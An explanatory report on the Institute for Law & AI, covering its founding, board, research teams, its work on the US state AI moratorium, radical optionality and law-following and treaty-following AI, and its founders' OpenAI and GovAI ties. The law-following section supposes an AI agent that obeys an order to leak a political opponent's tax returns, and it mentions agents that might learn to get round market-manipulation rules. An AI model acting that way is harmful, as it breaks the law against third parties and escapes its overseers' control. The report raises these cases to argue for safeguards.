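# The Institute for Law &amp; AI: its leaders, staff, arrivals and departures

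## What is the institute, and what does its director do?

The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, is an independent think tank that works on the legal problems that artificial intelligence raises. It publishes research, consults for governments, universities and companies, and runs fellowships for people who want to enter the field. A small group at Harvard started it around 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, and its founder, Christoph Winter, still directs it. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, published in the first half of 2026, the institute has a postal address in Boston but works mainly from Washington, DC, and Cambridge in England. Two other bodies come up repeatedly in its history. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research non-profit that began at Oxford University. The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules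 for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots.

LawAI has three research teams, according to its "about" page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. US Law and Policy works on current American debates about what powers agencies already have over AI, how the law might use computing power as a trigger for regulation, and how liability and insurance law will apply when an AI system causes harm. EU Law works on the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, particularly its chapter on general-purpose models and how regulators will enforce it. These two teams serve policymakers who need an answer soon. Legal Frontiers develops ideas for later use, on AI agents and on international institutions that do not exist yet.

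### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI dates its origins to 2019 at Harvard Law School, where Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, who then used the surname Schuett. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 August 2020, the project traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good.) So the idea came in 2018, work started in late 2019 by the project's later account, and the non-profit was founded in 2020.

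The launch post lists a founding team of four, led by Winter. At the time, Winter had posts at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. O'Keefe was at OpenAI and GovAI, Martínez at MIT, and Freund at Goethe University Frankfurt. By the public launch, the team had raised two rounds of funding from the donor Ben Delo, registered the organisation as a charity, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer fellowship. They were also considering setting up a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years, but the organisation has stayed independent.

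AI was only one item on the first agenda. The founders wanted to establish "legal priorities research", their term for working out which problems legal scholars ought to study and then studying them. They drew on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and chose four areas: advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. The work still extended beyond AI in 2022, when one member of staff surveyed biosecurity experts, another author wrote a chapter on extreme climate change, and the project ran a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophes.

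The narrowing began that year, and the Legal Priorities Project explained why in its report on 2022, published in 2023. The team now expected very powerful AI sooner than before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take the subject seriously, and researchers were starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. Academics and policymakers had also become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist causes. The team thought it had already made much of the general legal case for protecting future generations and expected diminishing returns from making it again. The project planned to give more attention to US law, since an American company was the most likely to build very powerful AI. It also planned to write more reports for decision-makers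 and spend less of its effort on academic articles.

LawAI now explains the change more briefly. It says its team looked at challenges from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw a gap in rigorous research on it. This fits the 2023 explanation but leaves out FTX and longtermism. The 2023 explanation is probably more reliable, since the team wrote it while making the decision and included a reason that would not help promote the institute.

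The institute adopted its new name in the winter of 2023–24. In late November 2023 the forum post *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts* still attributed its reports to "LPP", the old initials. By February 2024 LawAI was advertising its summer fellowship under the new name, with "formerly the Legal Priorities Project" in brackets. The legal entity did not change. The non-profit still files its taxes as Legal Priorities Inc and lists "Institute for Law and AI" as its business name.

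### Winter's career and present posts

Winter trained as a lawyer in Germany. ITAM's *Christoph Winter*, a faculty profile from the Mexican university, lists a first state examination and a doctorate in law from Humboldt University of Berlin, a master's degree from King's College London, and periods of study at Harvard, Princeton and Sydney. The main source for dates is The Org's *Christoph Winter*, a business directory entry that is not a strong authority. It says he lectured at Humboldt from 2016 to 2019, held a research fellowship in psychology at Harvard from 2017 to January 2020, and then joined ITAM as an assistant professor of law. If that is right, he was working in psychology at the time, although the project he founded has its roots at Harvard Law School.

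Winter's earlier research drew on psychology. With Martínez, he surveyed legal academics around the world about protecting future generations, and compared how people in different cultures think about those generations' rights. His more recent papers are nearly all about AI. His LawAI staff profile, *Prof Christoph Winter*, lists work from 2024 and 2025 on how to define a "frontier model" in law, on thresholds of computing power, and on law-following AI, the proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them.

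As of the 2025 annual report, Winter was director of LawAI and held an assistant professorship in law and AI at Cambridge University, in its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches AI. According to the institute's tax return for 2024, the directorship takes 30 hours a week, less than a full-time job.

### Advising on the Code of Practice

Winter's best-known outside work is advising the European AI Office on the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, and those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of such models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced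 models, whose dangers the Act calls "systemic risks". It covers how a company should assess those risks, what a safety framework should contain, how to secure the model and how to report incidents.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page at one point listed 21 full signatories, with a note that some names might appear late. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI are on the list. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed,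 initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign any of the code. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

LawAI says Winter had "a unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, without giving further detail. He did not lead the drafting. The chapter's title page, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), names nine chairs and vice-chairs, and Winter is not among them. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine wrote that the Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. Nothing public shows which provisions Winter's advice changed.

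It is also unclear whether he still holds the role. His LawAI profile lists it as a past one, while *Dr Christoph Winter*, an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes him as a current adviser to the AI Office. The simplest explanation is that the Cambridge profile is older, or that he also advises the office on other matters.

In his message in the annual report, Winter calls the Code "the world's first comprehensive legal framework for general-purpose AI model compliance". That description is generous, because the Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in the AI Act, and a company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still meet them. But the Code matters in practice, because most of the leading Western developers have chosen to use it to show that they comply, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due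 to start in the second half of 2026.

### Two recommendations to the European Parliament

On 17 July 2025, a week after the Code came out, Winter spoke to the European Parliament's Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield, which deals with threats to democracy. Members of the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties also took part. He made two recommendations.

The first was to introduce law-following AI. Winter argued for it on democratic grounds. Laws come out of public deliberation, whereas a company decides alone which values to put into its model. Parliaments can also change the law, and an agent built to follow it would adjust to the change. And an agent that obeys every order is dangerous in the same way as an official who does so, so a duty to follow the law would protect democracy against whoever gives the orders.

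His second recommendation was to strengthen the European AI Office, which in his view lacked the capacity to build up the expertise it needs. Winter cited reports that Meta had offered a single AI researcher a pay package of €190 million, and said that the AI Office, which has to oversee the whole industry, operates on less. The annual report extends the comparison to the British and American government institutes that study AI safety, and puts the American one's budget at roughly $10 million a year. The comparison is loose, because a pay package may cover several years and the budgets are annual, but the difference is large enough that his point still holds. Winter was also asking for more resources for an office he had just advised, although LawAI is open about both facts.

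### Who oversees the director

As of the 2025 annual report, LawAI's board of directors has four members: Winter; Martínez, now a fellow and instructor at the University of Chicago Law School; Freund, a senior research fellow at GovAI; and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Winter therefore sits on the board that supervises his work as director, and two of the other three members founded the organisation with him.

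The tax returns of American non-profits are public, so changes to the board can be traced from the start. Those below come from *Legal Priorities Inc*, an entry in the database of returns kept by the news organisation ProPublica.

| Date | Change | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First return | Winter (president), Martínez (treasurer), Freund (secretary), O'Keefe, Bradly Condon |
| April 2021 | Condon leaves | Four founders |
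| March 2022 | Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, joins | Four founders and Leung |
| September 2023 | O'Keefe and Leung leave | Winter, Martínez, Freund |
| April 2024 | Trager joins | Winter, Martínez, Freund, Trager |

Between September 2023 and April 2024, the board had three members, all founders, and the institute changed its name during those months. Freund had moved from secretary to chair by the 2024 return, the latest in the database. The annual report lists the same four people, so the membership seems not to have changed since Trager arrived.

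LawAI declared four voting board members for 2024, two of them independent, according to Siviq, a site that republishes non-profits' tax data. Independence on the tax form depends mainly on money, and the two members paid that year were Winter ($192,500) and Martínez ($15,390), which leaves Freund and Trager as the independent members. Freund is less independent in a wider sense, being a founder whom LawAI also lists as a research affiliate, its term for an outside scholar with a formal tie to the institute. Trager is the only director for whom public records show no earlier role in the organisation.

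Board members sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year and do not vote on matters where they have a conflict. LawAI also told the tax authorities that it has an independent process for setting its chief executive's pay and that outside accountants audit its books. The recusal rule would leave a decision about Winter's own position to Martínez, Freund and Trager. But only the board can elect its members, so if those three were too close to Winter, LawAI has no membership or parent university that could replace them.

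Chief executives of small non-profits often sit on their own boards, and nothing in the filings suggests that the arrangement has worked badly at LawAI. But it is a thin governance structure for an institute that advises governments on how to hold powerful organisations to account, and that expected in 2026 to grow its staff by half within the year. LawAI was also setting up separate legal entities in the UK and the EU, which will need their own directors.

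## Who leads the research teams, and what do they work on?

Mackenzie Arnold leads US Law and Policy, and Cullen O'Keefe leads Legal Frontiers. Emily Gillett was interim head of EU Law when LawAI last listed the post publicly, in mid-2026. Two other senior people, Charlie Bullock and Matthijs Maas, wrote several of the institute's main publications.

Three of the five changed titles in 2026. The annual report, published in May, and a LawAI team list from the middle of the year have the old titles. AI Frontiers, an online magazine, still described Bullock as a Senior Research Fellow alongside an article dated 6 July. The new titles come from staff profiles. Bullock's profile lists a publication from October 2026 and O'Keefe's lists one from November, so both pages are at least that recent.

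| Person | Team | Title in the annual report (May 2026) | Latest public title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold | US Law and Policy | Director of US Policy | Managing Director of US Law & Policy (undated, after mid-2026) |
| Bullock | US Law and Policy | Senior Research Fellow | Senior Policy Director (October 2026 or later) |
| O'Keefe | Legal Frontiers | Director of Research | Managing Director of Research (November 2026 or later) |
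| Maas | Legal Frontiers | Senior Research Fellow | No change (May 2026 or later) |
| Gillett | EU Law | Interim Director of EU Law | No change (mid-2026) |

### US Law and Policy

Arnold has a law degree from Harvard. Before joining LawAI, he worked on public health law at a New York non-profit and clerked for Judge Joseph A. Greenaway Jr. on the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to LawAI's profile, his own research is on administrative law, decision-making in government agencies, and liability.

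Bullock studied law at Yale, where he was an editor of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He advises state and federal policymakers. LawAI's profile lists his recent subjects as whistleblower protection, the limits on what agencies can do under existing statutes, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption became the team's main public subject in 2025, when Congress came close to blocking nearly all state regulation of AI.

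### The moratorium and the Byrd Rule

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025) that this provision broke the procedural rules for such bills.

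Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and the Byrd Rule stops senators from using reconciliation for other kinds of policy. Under the rule, each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that doesn't directly affect the budget can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, vets the bill beforehand, and the majority party normally removes whatever she advises against.

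The House had attached its ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems. Weil thought it absurd to call a decade without state AI laws a necessary condition of that update. He also had precedents from 2021, when the parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both would have affected the budget far more directly than the ban.

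Senator Ted Cruz got around the problem by making the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule (Inside Global Tech, *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). So Weil's objection to the House text was no longer decisive, and LawAI's later arguments were about the drafting of the Senate text.

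In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) described two flaws that, as far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not yet ruled on. One was the amount of money at stake. The bill added $500 million in new broadband grants, but they read the ban as covering all $42.45 billion in the programme, so a state that accepted a little new money could lose its existing grant for enforcing an AI law. They acknowledged that a court might read the text differently. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted LawAI's analysis of this point before the vote.

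The other flaw was that private companies could enforce the ban. The text forbade states to enforce AI laws but did not say that loss of funding was the only penalty. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as allowing private companies to sue. An AI company could therefore ask a federal court to block a state law in advance, or use the ban as a defence if a state took it to court. Arnold and Bullock argued that this failed the "necessary term or condition" test, because a grant's conditions can include a state's promise to the Commerce Department but not a new legal right for companies outside the grant. Congress could have fixed the problem by making loss of the new money the only penalty.

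Three days after drafting that memo, they were analysing another version, which cut the ban to five years and, in an attempt to satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn, exempted laws on child sexual abuse material and on the use of a performer's voice or likeness. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists and was one of the laws Blackburn wanted to save, falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the amendment would probably have failed to protect it.

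The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. According to LawAI, the team briefed congressional staff that June and became a "go-to advisor" on the legal questions. The memos circulated, but they are hard to credit with the result, because a 99–1 vote means that nearly every senator had political reasons to drop the proposal, whatever they thought of its drafting.

### Bullock's case for narrow preemption

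Congressional Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) responded with a general account of how Congress should handle preemption. He thinks the federal government should ideally do most of the regulation of frontier AI development, because the models cross state lines. He doesn't oppose preemption itself, but he objects to preempting broadly and early, before Congress has decided what federal rules it wants.

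The argument is mainly historical. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. By then governments had decades of experience with air travel. Similarly, towns regulated electricity at first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress began regulating interstate sales in 1935, leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody could have sensibly divided authority that way in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also studied the history of emerging technologies and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

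Bullock concludes that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the new federal policy, so a federal transparency law would replace state transparency laws but not state laws on self-driving cars. If Congress wants no regulation at all in some area, he thinks it should decide that specifically. He also thinks the preemption should expire quickly, and suggests that two years might be short enough, since ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote.

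Bullock accepts that some bad state laws would take effect in the meantime. A harder problem is that his method needs a Congress that can return to the subject repeatedly, which he admits polarisation makes difficult. Someone who favours broad preemption could reply that if Congress is going to act only once, it should act broadly. Bullock answers that once state laws are gone, supporters of preemption have nothing left to bargain for, so the promised federal rules may never arrive.

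He applied these rules to a bill in July 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and would set up a licensing system for independent auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed and particularly liked its auditing provisions. Under Illinois's law, AI companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to compete by being lenient, whereas a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards. But he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because for three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

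The Out of Control newsletter essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* objected that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". A model is the trained network, and only a few companies build the expensive ones. Huge numbers of businesses build products on top of models, and most state AI laws regulate those products. The draft expressly preserves state laws on what happens once a model is deployed. Bullock feared for laws on children's use of chatbots because companies might be able to comply with them only by changing how they train a model. The essay replied that filters, parental controls and human review would usually be enough to comply.

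The critic has the better case on the wording. The draft's definitions refer to models throughout, and Bullock's summary of it as preempting all laws on "AI development" is too loose. Some doubt remains about how courts would treat a chatbot law that in practice forced changes in training, since no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock and his critic disagree more about what the draft means than about what it should do. Bullock had already said that if the sponsors meant to replace only state laws on frontier safety, a clarifying amendment would win over many opponents.

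### Radical optionality

LawAI has made "radical optionality" the theme of its work in 2026. The phrase comes from *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate it well later. The paper assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. It also assumes that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the need is obvious.

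Most of the proposals are about information and staff. Winter and Bullock want companies to publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to government. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing of models, better security against theft, and salaries that can attract experts. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

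They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold without waiting for the legislature to pass a new bill.

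Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with all the recommendations but questioned how safe the new powers would be. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) wrote that a motivated government can turn a legal power into something much more forceful than its drafters imagined. Winter and Bullock had anticipated a version of this concern, and they say that their measures mostly gather information and build expertise, that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that they deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers.

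That reply works well for hiring and whistleblower protection. It works less well for the proposal on definitions, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can also decide which companies the law covers. The objection also affects Winter and Bullock's argument that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify a policy's cost. Their argument holds if a policy that fails only wastes money, but not if it could also lead to abuse of power.

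### Legal Frontiers and law-following AI

To guard against abuse, Winter and Bullock suggest, among other safeguards, that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The idea comes from the Legal Frontiers team. LawAI lists O'Keefe as the team's leader and as Managing Director of Research. The team earlier produced "Chips for Peace", a framework for international AI governance, but in 2025 it worked mainly on law-following AI.

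The central paper is *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Winter and LawAI's research manager, Janna Tay. It defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts.

Suppose a tax official orders their AI agent to copy and leak a political opponent's confidential tax returns. An agent built only to obey would do it, but a law-following agent would refuse and still help the official with lawful tasks.

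The main argument starts from the ordinary law on people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. *Law-Following AI* points out that this law assumes they have their own duty to obey the law, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, restates the reasoning. Without that duty, an employer could hand illegal work to a subordinate and keep the benefit. A human subordinate may also refuse or tell someone, and can go to prison. An AI agent has no duty to obey the law by default, and punishing it would mean little. Courts can punish the person who gave the order, but only after the harm, and perhaps not at all if that person controls the prosecutors.

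The idea that AI agents should follow the law matters most inside government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want officials to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, has described the danger as a "Unitary Artificial Executive", a president who no longer depends on human officials to carry out orders. O'Keefe's 2026 publications also cover AI in the executive branch and how Congress might approve major government uses of it.

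The most serious objection is that human law may be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives two reasons. First, some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI agents do them very fast or in huge numbers, and large groups of agents might learn to get round market manipulation rules written for human traders. Second, many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. The paper responds that engineers will have to work on the problem and legislatures may have to change the law.

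O'Keefe's narrower reply is that agents need to follow only "some defined set" of laws, as he explained in the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in his earlier series on the subject. A commenter thought the laws worth including would be too few or too trivial to bother with, but O'Keefe considered this unlikely.

The narrower version makes the problem of intent more manageable, because the list can start with prohibitions that an agent can recognise from the conduct alone. But it doesn't address harmful acts that no law forbids. It also weakens the democratic argument that Winter made to the European Parliament, because a company that chooses which laws go on the list takes back some of the power the proposal was supposed to give legislatures.

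The proposal has at least drawn in other scholars. LawAI held a two-day workshop on it in Cambridge in August 2025, and the resulting report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has 32 named authors.

### Matthijs Maas and treaties

Maas works on the international side of Legal Frontiers. He came to the institute from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to humanity's survival. LawAI's profile also lists a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen and earlier work in diplomacy and at think tanks on international security. He researches how to design international institutions for AI and how AI may change international law. His book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025, is part of that research.

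In December 2025 Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the law-following idea to agreements between states. Their paper, *Treaty-Following AI*, is about whether developers could build agents that refuse to break a treaty. States often hesitate to sign treaties because they expect the other side to cheat. If both governments ran important work through such agents, each would have more reason to trust the other, and part of the treaty would in effect carry itself out. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat this as a possible new way for states to bind themselves and also examine the technical, legal and political obstacles.

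Verification is an obvious problem. A government that wanted to cheat could use a different agent for the forbidden work, so the other side would need to know about all the government's systems, including secret military ones. States also disagree about what treaties mean, and an agent would have to follow somebody's interpretation. The idea looks more promising for routine obligations that outsiders can check than for arms control, where trust is scarcest.

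### EU Law

Gillett came to AI policy after 15 years as a courtroom lawyer. She was an English barrister and a Hong Kong solicitor, and specialised in failures of corporate governance, especially large cross-border frauds. She then led the European AI governance team at a non-profit before joining LawAI, whose website profile lists her as a Senior Research Scholar.

That profile is probably older than the annual report, which lists Gillett as Interim Director of EU Law. An undated earlier team list from LawAI also lists her as a Senior Research Scholar and shows no director of EU Law. There is no public record of a predecessor, so the post may have been new or vacant when she took it. There is also no public record of a permanent successor, and the mid-2026 team list, the latest evidence of who runs the team, still lists her as interim director.

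The team's largest project is the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, which LawAI produces with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. Winter is its general editor. A legal commentary explains a statute provision by provision, and this one is the first devoted to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The first part, published in April 2026, covers Chapter V, the core of those rules, and the editors are adding further parts as they finish them. About a dozen outside contributors have worked on it with LawAI's editors.

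The contributors set out the strongest arguments for each plausible reading of an unclear provision, and say so when they prefer one. For example, the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one, which would bring a full set of legal duties. The answer could decide whether the company has to comply with the rules for model providers at all.

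## What links do the founders have with OpenAI and GovAI?

Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI for more than four years before joining LawAI, and Jonas Freund now works at GovAI. Eric Martínez has spent his career at universities and at LawAI, and no public record shows him working at OpenAI or GovAI. The founders often held two or three positions at once, so readers can easily mistake an extra affiliation for a change of job.

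| Founder | Main post | Held at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | OpenAI, August 2019 to about April 2024 | GovAI research affiliate (by January 2020); board of the Legal Priorities Project, 2020 to September 2023 |
| O'Keefe | LawAI, since 2024 | GovAI research affiliate |
| Freund | GovAI, probably since 2022 | LawAI board member and research affiliate |
| Martínez | MIT, 2019 to 2024 | LawAI research fellow, 2020 to 2024; board member since 2020 |
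| Martínez | University of Chicago Law School, since 2024 | LawAI board member |

### O'Keefe's years at OpenAI

O'Keefe interned at GovAI in the summer of 2018, when he was a law student at Harvard and GovAI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He graduated in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. By January 2020 he was also a GovAI research affiliate, according to his online question-and-answer session with effective altruists, *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (O'Keefe, 2020).

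Asked what he did all day, O'Keefe replied that the policy team argued for its goals inside the company, published research, and lobbied outsiders publicly and privately. He had mostly done the internal advocacy and the research. Asked what he would tell the US president about AI safety, he said he hadn't thought much about it because he was concentrating on research and on persuading the industry. He did suggest an exemption from antitrust law, which can penalise competitors for coordinating, so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. He now works on a very different question, how Congress should control the government's use of AI.

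He was helping to set up the Legal Priorities Project in the same months. His introduction to the session did not mention it, but the project was not yet public. Its launch post that August gave both his OpenAI and GovAI affiliations. For about three years, an OpenAI employee sat on the board of an organisation that studied how the law should treat advanced AI. For the last eighteen months of that period, Jade Leung, who had joined from OpenAI, held another of the board's five seats.

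That was a conflict of interest, even though the project disclosed O'Keefe's job from the start. There is no public evidence that OpenAI influenced the project's research, and for much of the period AI was only one of the project's subjects.

LawAI says O'Keefe went on to lead OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team. Rosie Campbell, who left the company later in 2024, also led the team. Neither person's dates in the job are public.

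Cullen O’Keefe's GovAI affiliation outlasted his OpenAI job. LawAI's *Cullen O’Keefe*, a profile from November 2026 or later, still describes him as a GovAI research affiliate. GovAI's *Cullen O’Keefe* also lists him as an affiliate, but it calls him a "Founding Advisor and Board member" of the Legal Priorities Project as well. The board membership is out of date, since he left the board in 2023 and LawAI's 2025 annual report does not include him among the directors. The GovAI profile also gives his job as Director of Research at LawAI. His title is now Managing Director of Research, so GovAI probably updated the profile in 2024 or 2025 without removing the older line. Its wording also makes LawAI and the Legal Priorities Project look like two organisations.

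### The departure in 2024

O'Keefe appears to have resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*, based on his LinkedIn page. His Lawfare contributor profile, *Cullen O'Keefe*, lists his time there as 4.5 years. August 2019 to April 2024 is about four years and eight months, a difference that rounding could explain.

The closest thing to a public reason is a line from one of his posts, quoted by Gizmodo, in which he said he was still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The line describes what he wanted to do next and contains no complaint about OpenAI, though the word "independent" suggests that he saw some value in working outside a company.

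Others have read more into O'Keefe's departure because of its timing. A commentary in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, and counted O'Keefe among the departing staff with "safety-focused job descriptions". It also counted Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague on the governance team who left that same spring.

That argument fits Kokotajlo. He wrote that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reported. It also fits Jan Leike, who resigned in May as co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

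But several people left for other reasons, or gave none. Leike's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that he trusted the company to make AGI "both safe and beneficial" (quoted in Fortune, 17 May 2024). Fortune reported on 15 May 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August.

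More people left the policy side, where O'Keefe had worked, in the autumn. Miles Brundage left in October, and Fortune (2024) linked his decision to problems over the research he wanted to publish. Campbell followed. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, she cited Brundage's departure and the closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team as factors, and told colleagues she could pursue the mission "more effectively externally". O'Keefe's statement resembles Campbell's more than Kokotajlo's, since O'Keefe and Campbell both describe continuing the same work from outside. But Campbell also described what had gone wrong inside OpenAI, and the AGI Readiness team closed months after O'Keefe had left.

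O'Keefe's statement was bland, but probably not because OpenAI had forbidden him to say more. For years, the company had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that tried to find out who was still bound, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. O'Keefe was one of only seven people who had publicly said the terms did not apply to them, either because he had declined to sign or because OpenAI had never offered him the agreement.

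So he was free to criticise the company, at least in general terms. He may still have been bound by confidentiality, which a former employee commenting under the post thought was a bigger obstacle to criticism than the promises. People who want to keep working with AI companies have other reasons to be polite. His silence is weak evidence that he left on good terms, and no evidence that he shared Kokotajlo's or Leike's view.

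### Freund's move to GovAI

Freund's earlier work and profiles are under the name Jonas Schuett. For example, a publications list that LawAI kept in 2025 credits Jonas Schuett with "Defining the Scope of AI Regulations", a 2021 article that now appears on LawAI's *Jonas Freund* page.

*Jonas Schuett*, a profile published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation he advises on AI risk, gives the fullest account of his work before GovAI. It lists three earlier posts without dates: expert adviser on AI at the UK Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates British government policy; research fellow at LawAI; and policy research intern at Google DeepMind. If the profile puts the most recent job first, as such profiles usually do, he started at DeepMind, then went to LawAI and then the Cabinet Office. That order is a guess, and the posts could have overlapped with each other or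 with his doctorate at Goethe University Frankfurt, which he had not quite finished when the profile appeared.

The publications list on GovAI's *Jonas Freund* seems to run from newest to oldest. Its last entry is a submission about the initial draft of a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST published that draft in March 2022, so Freund was probably at GovAI that year. This also means his fellowship was at the Legal Priorities Project, although the OECD uses the institute's later name.

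He now leads GovAI's Risk Management Team. Much of his research is about what companies should do before releasing a powerful model, including how much risk to accept and how to write a "safety case", a report explaining why a system is safe enough. He also worked on a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, which found broad support for many proposed safety practices.

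Freund stayed on the board of LawAI, which he had helped to found, after his main employer changed. He is also a research affiliate there.

GovAI says that Freund "regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments", but doesn't name the companies or say whether they pay him. LawAI also advises governments, often about how to regulate those same companies, so Freund, who oversees LawAI, may have clients with an interest in its recommendations. LawAI bars board members from voting where they have a conflict of interest. That rule would apply to him, but outsiders cannot check how often he has had to abstain.

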